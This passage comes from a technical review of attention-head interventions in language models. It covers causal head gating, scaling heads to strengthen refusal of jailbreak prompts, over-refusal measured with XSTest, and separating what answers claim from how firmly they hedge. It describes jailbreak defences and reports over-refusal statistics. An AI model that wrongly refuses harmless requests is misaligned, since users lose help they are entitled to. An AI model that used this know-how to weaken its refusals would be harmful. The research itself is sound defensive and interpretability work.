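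Some of the variation may come from the optimization itself, particularly for heads close to the threshold of 0.5. To distinguish this from real dependence on other heads, one could take a head whose label differs between two fits and close it within each fitted mask. If the loss rises in one mask but not in the other, the head's role does depend on the other heads. Whatever the cause, a single fit is not enough to describe a head, and Nam and colleagues recommend several.

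### The contrastive variant

Causal head gating finds the heads that a task needs without showing what each one contributes. A model that sees ten pairs of opposites and then a new word has to infer the task from the examples and also produce the opposite. The facilitating heads include those for both steps. To separate them, Nam and colleagues fit one set of gates on two datasets, one to retain ($D_R$) and one to forget ($D_F$):

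$$L_{\text{contrastive}}(G) = L(G; D_R) - L(G; D_F)$$

The loss falls when the model predicts the retained answers well and the forgotten ones badly, so training should close the gates on heads needed only for the forgotten dataset. Nam and colleagues specify a negative λ, but the same penalty appears in both terms of this formula and cancels out. Their implementation presumably keeps the penalty in some form, since otherwise λ would have no effect.

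They used six word tasks: opposites, capitalization, countries and capitals, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each task had two kinds of prompt. One contained ten examples, from which the model had to infer the task. The other contained a written instruction and a single example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth, using Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The accuracy on singular to plural, when that was the task left out, was as follows:

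| Gates | Prompts with ten examples | Prompts with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Fitted to retain examples and forget instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Fitted to retain instructions and forget examples | 0% | 21% |

Closing the heads needed for instructions left the model able to learn from examples, but closing those needed for examples also removed most of its ability to follow the instruction. Across all six tasks, suppressing learning from examples preserved accuracy with instructions in three, and suppressing instruction following preserved accuracy with examples in four. Accuracy was preserved in both directions only for English to French and present to past tense, and in neither direction for opposites.

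Nam and colleagues conclude that the heads for following instructions may be separable from those for learning from examples, to a degree that depends on the task. The most informative result is that accuracy stayed high on some of the retained prompts. A collapse on the forgotten prompts is less surprising, because the loss rewards it without limit and any damage specific to that format would contribute to it. The collapse did extend to a task outside the fit, so it wasn't limited to particular words. The instruction prompts also include a single example, so the two conditions overlap somewhat, which may be one reason why forgetting examples did more harm to some tasks.

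### Applying the contrast to content and delivery

The same approach could in principle separate the heads that determine what a model claims from those that determine how firmly it claims it. The two datasets would need the same questions and claims, with the claims stated plainly in one and hedged in the other. For a question about the capital of Poland, one would contain "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and the other "I'm not certain, but the capital of Poland may be Warsaw". Fitting the gates to retain the plain answers and forget the hedged ones should close the heads needed only for hedging.

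The standard loss covers every word of the answer. Since the hedged answer also contains "Warsaw", the fit could succeed partly by making the correct city less likely after a hedge. It would be better to compute the forgetting term only on the hedging words, and the retaining term on the claim in both kinds of answer. A second fit would retain the hedging words and forget the claims. If both fits worked on new subjects and left the retained part intact, that would be good evidence that hedging and claims depend on separate heads. The singular-to-plural result shows why both directions are necessary, since an experiment that tested only one could have reported a clean separation.

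The questions should include some that the model gets wrong, and the claim in each case should be the model's own answer. Otherwise the fit would cover only hedging on correct answers and might miss heads that respond to an actual lack of knowledge.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to such an experiment in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, though they measure confidence by the probability of the chosen option in a multiple-choice test, not by the wording of an answer. They divided a model's answers into four classes, according to whether the answer was correct or wrong and whether confidence was high or low. They applied causal head gating to each class, using the model's own answers as the targets, and looked for heads that produce confident errors.

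Removing all the heads that facilitated confident wrong answers reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from about 60 to 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Removing the same number of random heads reduced it to 21 per cent. The drop means that the heads supporting confident errors can't all be specific to errors, as one would expect if a model uses many of the same heads to choose an option whether it is right or wrong.

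In their final method, Ren and colleagues remove only about six to eight heads, which they select by combining results from the confident wrong and confident correct answers. Accuracy stayed at about 61 per cent, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.9 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities without changing any head, left a gap of 5.7 points. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, so the experiment is weak evidence that some heads control confidence separately from content.

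They also use "interfering" for heads that Nam and colleagues would call irrelevant, namely those that stay open in the fit that favours open gates and close in the one that favours closed gates. Removing all such heads for the confident correct answers cut accuracy to 43 per cent. A group of heads can therefore matter on a full test even if it was unnecessary in a fit to a small selection of answers, here typically fewer than 50 examples over all four classes.

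### Why a fitted gate is not a point on a sweep

A gate of 0.5 is the value at which the optimizer found the lowest loss. It doesn't show, as a sweep would, how the model behaves at α = 0.5 or at other values.

An intermediate gate value may mostly reflect the penalty. In the example with independent heads, a head that lowers the loss by 0.45 ends with $G^- = 0.67$ when λ is −0.1 and $G^- = 0.87$ when λ is −0.05, although its effect on the model is the same. A gate can also stop at an intermediate value because the head helps at half strength and hurts at full strength. In that case, $G^+$ and $G^-$ should both lie near that value, but we would still need a sweep to show how quickly the loss rises on either side.

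All the gates are also fitted at the same time. One head may get a gate of 0.5 when hundreds of others are close to 0, whereas a sweep of one head normally leaves the others at 1.

Causal head gating is therefore more useful for choosing heads than for measuring their effects. A reasonable procedure is to run several fits, take the heads that facilitate in most of them, and sweep each head's factor on new prompts. If a head's curve is flat in the unmodified model, one can repeat the sweep with the other heads at their $G^-$ values. For heads D and E, only this second sweep would show an effect, because the backup is closed during it.

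## Heads that affect compliance with harmful requests: weakening against removal

Two studies scale attention heads to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that removing heads clearly reduced compliance, but halving the output of selected heads had little dependable effect. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut the share of attacks that Llama 3.1 8B failed to reject from 12.5 to 0.4 per cent without removing any heads. The two results are compatible because Obidov and colleagues scaled a fifth of the model's heads at once, up as well as down, with factors trained to produce refusals. That training also makes their results weak evidence about what any single head normally does.

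### Attention patterns that did not predict compliance

Gautam and colleagues mainly study consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt the same way with or without misleading text around it. An appendix describes three experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The researchers suspected that the text surrounding a harmful request makes the model comply by drawing its attention away from the request.

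The test covered Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and used only requests that each model refused when asked plainly. The surrounding text drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model then complied or refused. The shift in attention therefore can't explain why some jailbreaks work and others fail.

Next, they sampled 100 answers to a single jailbreak prompt from each of three models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, a linear classifier could predict from the residual stream whether an answer would comply. But the classifier used activations from the answer's tokens, so it may partly have detected an apology or agreement the model had already begun to write. Neither experiment identifies a component that causes compliance, so the researchers then changed individual heads.

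### Screening, ranking and scaling the heads

The head experiment has three steps:

1. Score the heads by a simple measure of their activity. The researchers compared the change in the size of a head's output, the variance of its output, and a high percentile of the change at individual tokens.
2. Remove high-scoring heads on a training set of prompts, and rank them by how much their removal reduces compliance.
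3. Change the top-ranked heads on held-out jailbreak prompts and measure compliance again.

Gautam and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2.0, or set them to zero. They also tried adding a bias to the attention scores, which changes where a head attends.

The unmodified model complied with 74 per cent of the held-out prompts. Removing the top-ranked heads reduced this rate much more than any partial change did, especially when the heads were chosen by the screen based on output size. Removing heads chosen by the other two screens reduced it less consistently. Partial scaling and attention biases had weak and inconsistent effects, even on heads that ranked as important in the ablation tests. The paper shows these changes in bar charts and describes them without giving percentages.

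The ranking orders heads by their effect at α = 0, so it favours heads that respond well to removal, including any that respond only to removal. Testing on new prompts corrects for chance results but not for this bias. Ranking heads by their effect at α = 0.5 might have identified others for which weakening is enough.

### Why halving a head may do so little

One possible reason is that compliance is a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose that a model complies when the first word of a compliant answer has a higher logit than the first word of a refusal, and that the selected heads add 1.2 to this lead. If the heads' effect on the lead is exactly proportional to α, four prompts might respond as follows:

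| Lead at α = 1 | Lead at α = 0.5 | Lead at α = 0 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | Refuses at 0.5 and at 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | Refuses only at 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | Refuses only at 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | Complies throughout |

If most prompts resemble the two in the middle, halving the heads' outputs changes few answers and removing them changes many, even though the underlying response changes linearly with the scaling factor.

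The result at α = 2.0 is slight evidence against this explanation. Doubling the heads' output adds 1.2 to the lead, as much as removal subtracts, so it should turn some refusals into compliance, but Gautam and colleagues found no reliable effect here either. However, the model refused only 26 per cent of the prompts before the heads were scaled, and those refusals may have been too firm to reverse.

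Compensation by later components can explain the gap only if it has a limit. If self-repair were proportional, halving the heads' outputs would still have half the effect of removing them. A backup that starts only after removal would make removal look weaker, the opposite of what happened. But if later components could restore at most 0.6 logits, they would cancel the whole loss at α = 0.5 and only half the loss at α = 0. The evidence from Ahmad and colleagues favours proportional repair, though they mostly tested neurons.

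Testing only one factor between 1 and 0, namely 0.5, adds to the uncertainty. The response could have been a sudden step anywhere below 0.5 or a smooth curve that steepens towards zero. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) does not show what happens between 0.5 and 0. It introduces a scaling factor for heads that suppress refusals in reasoning models, but sets the factor to zero in the ablation test, where removing 3 per cent of heads brought the probability of harmful outputs below 10 per cent.

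Random variation could explain why partial scaling sometimes raised compliance and sometimes lowered it. With 100 prompts, for example, a compliance rate of 74 per cent has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. But if removal had a large effect, noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap between weakening and removal. If removal lowered compliance by 40 points, a proportional response at α = 0.5 would be a 20-point drop, which should be visible even with 100 prompts.

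Removal may also reduce compliance by confusing the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) describes a Qwen model that, as more heads were removed, increasingly answered a harmful request by apologizing and saying it did not understand. The paper interprets this as uncertainty, not as a recovery of safe behaviour. A test that measures only compliance would count such an answer as a success.

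To check for general damage, Gautam and colleagues removed the same heads on ordinary harmless instructions, with and without harmless surrounding text, and the model's behaviour stayed close to baseline. That makes general damage less likely, but jailbreak prompts are often longer and stranger than these instructions, and a damaged model might fail on them first. All of these controls vary the prompt, so a more direct test would be to remove other heads of similar output size on the same jailbreak prompts.

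The held-out prompts make it unlikely that the effect of removal is an accident of selection, but they can't distinguish a threshold from limited compensation. Measuring the log-probabilities of a fixed refusal opening and a fixed compliant opening at more values of α could. With a threshold, the difference between the log-probabilities should change steadily while the answers change abruptly. With limited compensation, the difference should stay nearly flat until the compensation runs out. General damage should make both openings less likely.

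### A new factor for every prompt token

Obidov and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small controller for each selected head. At every token of the prompt, the controller computes a factor from the head's own query vector and multiplies the head output by it:

$$\alpha_t = \exp\!\left[\lambda \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde{q}_t \cdot w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right], \qquad \lambda = \ln 5$$

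Here $\tilde{q}_t$ is the query vector at token $t$, rescaled to a standard size, and $d$ is its length. The vector $w$ and the number $b$ are learned separately for each head. Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the factor lies between 0.2 and 5. If the expression in the round brackets is 0, the factor is 1 and the head is unchanged. At −1 the factor is 0.29, and at 1 it is 3.41. The controller can therefore weaken a head to a fifth of its output but cannot remove or reverse it.

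The method scales heads only while the model processes the prompt, although the effect carries over into the answer.

In the smaller of the two main experiments, the training set contained 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The target for each harmful prompt was a refusal in the model's own style, and the target for each harmless prompt was the unmodified model's answer. Training has three stages:

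1. Train the controllers of all heads together.
2. Train the controllers along with a selection score for every head. At each step, the method adds random noise to the scores and scales only the top 20 per cent of heads. The noise lets it try different combinations.
3. Keep the 20 per cent of heads with the highest scores and continue training their controllers.

For Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 heads, this leaves about 205 controllers with 129 learned numbers each, or roughly 26,000 in total.

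### Over-refusal as a side effect

A model that refused everything would reject every attack, so a test of safety also has to measure refusals of harmless requests. Over-refusal is the rejection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that stronger safety training can make a model reject prompts such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) includes figurative language, such as "How do I destroy my inbox before Monday morning?" According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), XSTest and OR-Bench are two test sets built to measure over-refusal.

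Obidov and colleagues used 2,115 harmful prompts of nine types, 500 ordinary instructions and 250 prompts from XSTest. They compared their method with others, including the one from *ASGuard* (2025). ASGuard first identifies heads that are vulnerable to jailbreaks, then learns a fixed set of factors for each head, one for every coordinate of its output, and finally fine-tunes the model. With 30 training prompts, the results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows:

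| Method | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless prompts wrongly refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.47% | 99.40% | 7.60% | 53.13% |
| AttentionSwitch | 99.57% | 98.00% | 13.20% | 53.63% |
| ASGuard | 89.98% | 99.40% | 9.60% | 52.78% |
| Safety fine-tuning of all weights | 98.68% | 4.40% | 98.80% | 24.15% |

The rejection rate alone isn't enough to judge a defence. With safety fine-tuning, the model rejected nearly as many attacks as it did with AttentionSwitch, but it also refused almost everything else.

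AttentionSwitch reduced the number of successful attacks from 265 to 9 and raised the number of wrong refusals on XSTest from 19 to 33. This rise is modest and, given the reported standard errors of about 2 percentage points, only just distinguishable from chance. It also varies by model. With the same amount of training data, wrong refusals rose from 2.8 to 4.4 per cent in Gemma 3 27B, stayed at 10.8 per cent in Vicuna 13B, and fell slightly in DeepSeek 7B. Training on 120 prompts instead of 30 increased wrong refusals in all five models that Obidov and colleagues tested, from an average of 10.1 to 13.0 per cent, and increased the average rejection of attacks from 96.6 to 99.1 per cent.

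A rough calculation suggests that the method mostly increases refusals of harmful prompts, with some spillover to prompts that only sound harmful, rather than making Llama refuse more of everything. On attacks, the log-odds of refusal (the logarithm of refusals divided by non-refusals) rose by about 3.5. An equal rise on the XSTest prompts would have taken wrong refusals from 7.6 to about 73 per cent, far above the observed 13.2 per cent.

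The Llama results also show that tests on ordinary requests and general knowledge can miss over-refusal. Answers to ordinary requests fell by only 1.4 percentage points and MMLU scores did not fall, while wrong refusals on XSTest rose by 5.6 points. The harmless prompts in the study by Gautam and colleagues were ordinary instructions, so those results make it unlikely that the model refused more of everything, but they don't show whether it refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), which strengthens heads involved in detecting and refusing harmful requests by factors of 2, 3 and 4, reports MMLU scores as a check on this scaling. MMLU tests for lost knowledge, but few of its multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects would provoke a refusal.

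Over-refusal resembles over-hedging. Both involve a behaviour that should depend on the prompt but increases on prompts where it isn't wanted, and only a test on those prompts can detect the problem.

The improvement was smaller when attackers could adapt their prompts to the defended model. In the harder of two such tests, Llama with the method rejected 78.3 per cent of attacks, compared with 71.5 per cent without it. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so this difference could be due to chance. The other four models improved by 31 to 45 points on the same test.

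### One factor per head or one per dimension

Multiplying a head's output by a single positive factor keeps its direction, but using a separate factor for each coordinate can change it. For example, if a head's output is (3, 4), a single factor of 0.5 gives (1.5, 2), which points the same way. Factors of 0.5 and 1 give (1.5, 4), which points in a different direction. Scaling coordinates separately can suppress part of what the head writes and keep the rest, so its effect doesn't show what happens when the whole head is weakened.

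The individual coordinates of a head's output also have no fixed meaning in the architecture. Rotating the head's value vectors and applying the inverse rotation to its slice of the output projection leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. Scaling the whole output by a single factor has the same effect before and after this change, but scaling each coordinate by its own factor generally does not.

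Obidov and colleagues compared the two kinds of scaling within their own method, using 30 training prompts and 20 per cent of heads. The averages over five models were:

| Scaling | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless prompts wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per head | 96.57% | 97.68% | 10.08% |
| One factor per dimension | 96.21% | 95.88% | 12.72% |

Using separate factors instead of a single one did not make the models reject more attacks on average, and the side effects were worse in every model. Llama's rate of wrong refusals was 14.0 per cent with separate factors and 13.2 per cent with a single one, a negligible difference. The gap was larger in Vicuna (15.6 against 10.8 per cent) and Gemma (9.6 against 4.4 per cent).

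The researchers prefer a single factor because it preserves the direction of the head output. Overfitting could also explain the difference, since a controller with a separate factor for every coordinate can more easily fit peculiarities of 30 prompts. A single factor is still preferable for testing a head's role, because the result then depends on one quantity.

### Trained factors and a head's ordinary role

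Obidov and colleagues can change refusals without removing heads partly because they scale so many. When they selected 1 per cent of heads, with 30 training prompts, the five models rejected 77.6 per cent of attacks on average, compared with 71.2 per cent with no defence. With 20 per cent of heads, the models rejected 96.6 per cent. Partial scaling of a small group therefore had a modest effect, which fits the weak results in the appendix of Gautam and colleagues.

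Scaling many heads together can have a strong effect even if each head normally contributes very little. Suppose that 100 heads each add 0.02 to the logit of a refusal. Removing one lowers the logit by 0.02, which a test of single heads is unlikely to detect. Multiplying the outputs of all 100 by 5 raises their total contribution from 2 to 10, enough to change many answers. The training would then assign large factors to heads that hardly matter in the unmodified model. Yu and colleagues' reversal of the head for capitals has a similar limitation, since it shows what the head's output can do at an abnormal strength.

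Each controller calculates its scaling factor from the query vector, which may contain information about whether the prompt is harmful. The controller can therefore act as a small detector that turns a head up on harmful prompts and leaves it unchanged on others. Some of the effect may come from this trained detector rather than from the head's ordinary output, with the head only providing a way to influence the answer.

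Obidov and colleagues also trained a version with a fixed factor for each head, which removes the detector. With fixed factors, Llama rejected 98.1 per cent of attacks, so most of the improvement remained. OpenChat 7B rejected only 56.3 per cent with fixed factors, compared with 91.6 per cent when the factors depended on the prompt and 43.2 per cent with no intervention. The benefit of prompt-dependent factors therefore differs greatly between the two models.

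Several choices of heads also gave similar results. The models rejected an average of 94.7 per cent of attacks when the researchers trained controllers on heads selected by ASGuard's procedure, and 92.3 per cent when they scaled every head. Training runs shared about 74 per cent of their selected heads, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. This overlap makes them good candidates for an ordinary sweep, with the controllers switched off, to test whether these heads normally affect refusals.

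## Measuring content and delivery separately, and checking for over-hedging

Scaling a head may change what a model's answers claim or how firmly they claim it. The researcher therefore needs to score each answer twice, once for content, based only on its claims, and once for delivery, based only on how it states them. If the model begins to hedge more, the researcher also has to check that the added hedging falls mainly on wrong answers. Before scaling, Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, hedged on wrong answers barely more often than on correct ones. On 100 cooking questions, it stated 91.4 per cent of its correct answers and 90.5 per cent of its wrong ones with confidence.

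### Content: a checklist of facts

The cooking questions come from *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*. For each question, another language model, DeepSeek V3.2, independently listed three to five facts that the answer should state. The content score, called coverage, is the share of these facts that appear in the answer. An answer counts as correct if its coverage is at least 0.5.

The cut-off hides some changes and exaggerates others. If the list has four facts, an answer can go from stating four to stating two and still count as correct, but going from two to one makes it wrong. In a sweep, it is better to plot average coverage and use the correct-or-wrong label only for grouping answers. Coverage also ignores false additions, so an answer that states every required fact and an invented one gets a full score.

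If a model judges the answers, their delivery can affect the content score. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their claims. When Llama 3 8B was the judge, the share of GPT-4's correct answers that it accepted fell from 95.0 to 47.8 per cent. With Llama 3 70B, the share fell only from 94.8 to 91.8 per cent, and human judges showed no such bias. In a sweep scored by the smaller judge, scaling a head that affected only hedging could appear to remove half of the model's knowledge. A researcher can test a judge in advance by giving it plain and hedged versions of the same answers, which should get the same content score.

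### Delivery: assertion, hedging, tone and format

Delivery is whatever can change in an answer while its claims stay the same. It includes expressed doubt, tone (such as warm or curt) and format (such as headings and lists). A short program can count words, headings and list items, but tone and doubt usually need a judge. Doubt, tone and format should be scored separately, because a head might affect an answer's format without affecting how certain it sounds.

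Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define expressed doubt by its effect on a listener:

$$\mathrm{VU}(U \mid C) = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C)$$

Here $U$ is the answer, $C$ is the question, and $P$ is the claim the answer makes. The probability is what a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. If a model is asked for the 29th largest city in England, the reply "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" expresses more doubt than "Bournemouth". The definition doesn't depend on whether Bournemouth is correct.

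In practice, a language model usually rates how certain an answer sounds. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared such ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.884 on short texts. That is good agreement, but it doesn't settle how to score an answer that makes no claim. The judge's instructions in *MetaFaith* (2025) give the maximum decisiveness score to an answer that avoids the question, so a model that began to refuse would appear to become more assertive.

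Human raters can make similar mistakes. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in one that left out what the question was about. Many replies to the incomplete questions only asked for the missing information. The study's rules gave such replies a separate label, but the raters marked many of them as wrong answers, and the researchers later relabelled 247 replies. Both raters had made this mistake on the same 19 of the replies they both scored, so their high rate of agreement did not reveal the problem. Refusals and requests for clarification need their own category in both the content and the delivery score.

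The raters also disagreed at first about hedging. Their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.498, and it rose to 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. Perfect agreement suggests that they had settled on a simple rule, which may not match how an ordinary reader would understand every answer.

Assertion rates from different studies may not be comparable. Sadi and colleagues use "assertive" only for answers with words such as "definitely", and put plain statements in a middle category. By that definition, 2.1 per cent of the wrong answers were assertive, although 75.3 per cent contained no hedge. Gemma's cooking answers were labelled either assertive or hedged, so a plain statement would normally count as assertive.

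### The limits of counting hedge words

Counting words such as "perhaps" and "certainly" takes little compute and needs no judge, but it can score a sentence as the opposite of what it means. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, gives the example of a speaker who was "never absolutely totally confident", which a word count scored as highly certain. In 85 interviews with four public figures, all four appeared, by word count, to use more emphatic language in months when they were more negative. For the investor Ray Dalio, this correlation was 0.851 by word count but 0.206 when a language model classified each sentence in context.

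Chen attributes the errors to grammar such as negation, to words with several senses, and to expressions missing from the list. For example, "could" signals doubt in "this could be wrong" but not in "medieval cooks could not measure temperature". A total over a long word list can also mix opposite effects. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compiled 536 hedging terms from two earlier lists, and three reviewers judged that 386 signal more doubt, 46 signal more certainty, and 104, such as "atypical", do neither.

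*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more careful count. It matches whole words from a short list and ignores a match if a negation occurs in the three words before it. This filter would stop "absolutely" from counting as certainty in Chen's example, but it would not count the phrase as doubt. Such a count is useful mainly as a check on the judge. If the count and the judge's scores move in opposite directions during a sweep, someone should read the answers.

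Ranking hedges by strength is also unreliable. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked 13 models to answer questions from 11 datasets. They estimated how confident a model was when it used a particular phrase by measuring how rarely it contradicted its statement when it answered the same question again. For GPT-5, the confidence estimated for a phrase on one dataset was off by an average of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, for new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 for questions from other datasets.

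The distinction between hedging and not hedging was more stable across datasets than the ranking of the hedging phrases themselves. In Qwen3-32B, the ranking of phrases by confidence had an average correlation of 0.88 between datasets when "no hedge" counted as one of the phrases, but only 0.27 without it. This favours a two-way label, hedged or not, as the main delivery measure in a sweep.

### Four possible patterns

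With a content and a delivery score at every α, a sweep can give four results:

| Content | Delivery | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Steady | The head supports the claims | A content score that depends on answer length |
| Steady | Moves | The head affects how the model puts its claims | A content score too coarse to show lost facts |
| Moves | Moves | The head affects both, or one change causes the other | General damage |
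| Steady | Steady | The head has no visible effect at these factors | Self-repair, backup heads or insensitive scores |

In the first three rows, the tested heads must also have a clearly larger effect than matched control heads.

A non-significant change in a score does not show that the score is steady. Suppose scaling a head turns eight correct answers wrong and four wrong answers correct on a 100-question test. Accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 3. The change is not significant, but the interval includes a loss of 10 points. To claim that a head affects only delivery, the researcher should decide in advance how much loss of content is acceptable and show that the whole interval stays within that limit.

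If the content and delivery scores both change, the model may be hedging because it can no longer recall the facts. If hedging also increased on questions whose content score did not change, lost facts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another check is to compare the log-probabilities of fixed plain and hedged versions of the same claim, which keeps the content constant.

Several studies link heads to groups of words, which makes those heads candidates for the first pattern. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) measured how well the unembedding vectors of chosen words, such as country names, could reconstruct each head's output. In Mistral 7B, they reversed the sign of the outputs of the heads that ranked highest for countries. Reversing eight heads, 0.8 per cent of the total, noticeably reduced the score on trivia questions whose answer was a country. The score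 on other questions declined more slowly. Reversing the same number of random heads in the same layers had no significant effect.

This is good evidence that the heads' output affects content, but α was −1, so it doesn't show what weakening or removing the heads would do. The score was also F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference, so extra words usually lower it. If the reference is "Warsaw", the answer "Warsaw" scores 1, and "I think it might be Warsaw" scores about 0.29, although the claim is the same. Hedging could therefore look like lost knowledge. Hedging probably doesn't explain this result, because it would have to increase much more on questions about countries than on others.

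Basile and colleagues also reversed heads associated with toxic words. Reversing 32 heads reduced the number of toxic responses to 66 per cent of its original level on one set of prompts and 49 per cent on another. Reversing random heads typically gave 113 and 95 per cent. The researchers measured toxicity without checking which claims survived, so it is unclear whether the content or the delivery changed. Removing a swear word can leave a claim intact, but removing a threat changes the content. The same problem affects heads linked to sentiment words. In a restaurant review, "delicious" may be the main claim, but in instructions for making a sauce it is mostly tone.

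Ji and colleagues provide evidence for the second pattern, though they steered the residual stream rather than scaling heads. They computed a steering vector for uncertainty from questions that a model answered with much doubt and others it answered with little. Adding the vector made three models express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. Stronger interventions had larger effects. When they adjusted the strength for each question, Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct answers fell only from 48.5 to 46.4 per cent. So delivery can change by degrees with little loss of content, though the result does not show that any single head controls delivery.

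### Length, truncation and other confounds

Answer length can affect both the content and delivery scores. A longer answer has more room for required facts and more sentences that might contain a hedge. If each sentence independently had a 5 per cent chance of containing a hedge, a five-sentence answer would include at least one 23 per cent of the time and a 15-sentence answer 54 per cent of the time. The delivery label should therefore apply to the main claim, and the researcher should report answer length at every α. If length changes, the researcher can compare answers of similar length or ask for a fixed number of sentences in a second sweep.

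A limit on answer length can even reverse a result. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* first tested a fine-tuned model on programming problems with a limit of 512 tokens, and fine-tuning seemed to raise the score from 14.6 to 29.9 per cent. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the original model scored 36.0 per cent and the fine-tuned one 28.0 per cent. The paper attributes the false gain to the fine-tuned model's longer reasoning, but the lower limit seems to have mainly hurt the original model, whose score more than doubled when the limit rose. A head sweep should report how many answers reach the limit at each α.

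General damage to the model can also look like a change in delivery. Ji and colleagues tested for this by adding random vectors of similar strength in place of the uncertainty direction. On one set of trivia questions, the uncertainty direction lowered the rate of confident wrong answers from 23.3 to 19.0 per cent, while random vectors lowered it to 20.1 per cent. About three-quarters of the improvement could have come from disturbing the model in any direction. On another set, the uncertainty direction lowered the rate from 40.2 to 26.2 per cent, and random vectors accounted for just over a third of that drop.

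More severe damage to the model's answers is easier to see. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) report that steering several MLP layers at once could produce fragments such as "Einstein, but Einstein...". A judge that can only label answers as assertive or hedged would have to put such text in one of those categories. A third label for incoherent answers prevents this. If incoherent answers become more common at some value of α, that is a reason to stop interpreting the curve there.

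Some hedges also change the claim. "The capital may be Warsaw" makes the same claim as "The capital is Warsaw", with less confidence, but "The capital is Warsaw or Kraków" makes a weaker claim. In "The sauce usually splits when it boils", the word "usually" describes how often the sauce splits, and may make the sentence more accurate. A practical test is to delete the suspected hedge and ask whether the sentence would still be true in the same circumstances. If it would, the phrase belongs to delivery. Otherwise it belongs to content, and the checklist should state which version of the fact it requires.

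### The over-hedging check

Before any intervention, Gemma 4 E2B's answers to the 100 cooking questions fell into four groups:

| | Asserted | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53 | 5 | 58 |
| Wrong | 38 | 4 | 42 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Assertion asymmetry is the rate of assertion on wrong answers minus the rate on correct ones:

$$\frac{38}{42} - \frac{53}{58} = 0.905 - 0.914 = -0.009$$

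A model that asserted all its correct answers and hedged all its wrong ones would have an asymmetry of −1. An asymmetry of 0 means that the model asserts correct and wrong answers equally often. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* concludes that Gemma's delivery carried no information about correctness in these answers. With only 100 questions, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.11, so a weak relationship remains possible. Sadi and colleagues found one in larger models, which hedged 24.7 per cent of wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of correct ones. If every unhedged answer counts as asserted, the asymmetry for those models is −0.14.

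Now suppose that scaling a head makes Gemma hedge more while the same 58 answers stay correct. The last two rows of this table are invented:

| | Correct: asserted / hedged | Wrong: asserted / hedged | All hedged answers | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured baseline | 53 / 5 | 38 / 4 | 9 | −0.009 |
| Invented: over-hedging | 29 / 29 | 21 / 21 | 50 | 0 |
| Invented: informative doubt | 52 / 6 | 17 / 25 | 31 | −0.49 |

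In the over-hedging case, Gemma hedges half of each group. Confident errors fall from 38 to 21, but the hedges don't help the reader spot wrong answers, because 42 per cent of the 50 hedged answers are wrong, the same share as among all 100. In the informative case, the model hedges less often, but 25 of its 31 hedged answers are wrong, or 81 per cent. Reporting only the hedge rate or the number of confident errors could make the over-hedging model look more honest.

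Expressing doubt about correct answers has a downside, much as over-refusal does. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which a system added hedges based on an estimate of its own uncertainty. Acceptance of correct statements that it wrongly hedged fell from 87 to 49 per cent. Across all correct statements, acceptance fell by 18 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

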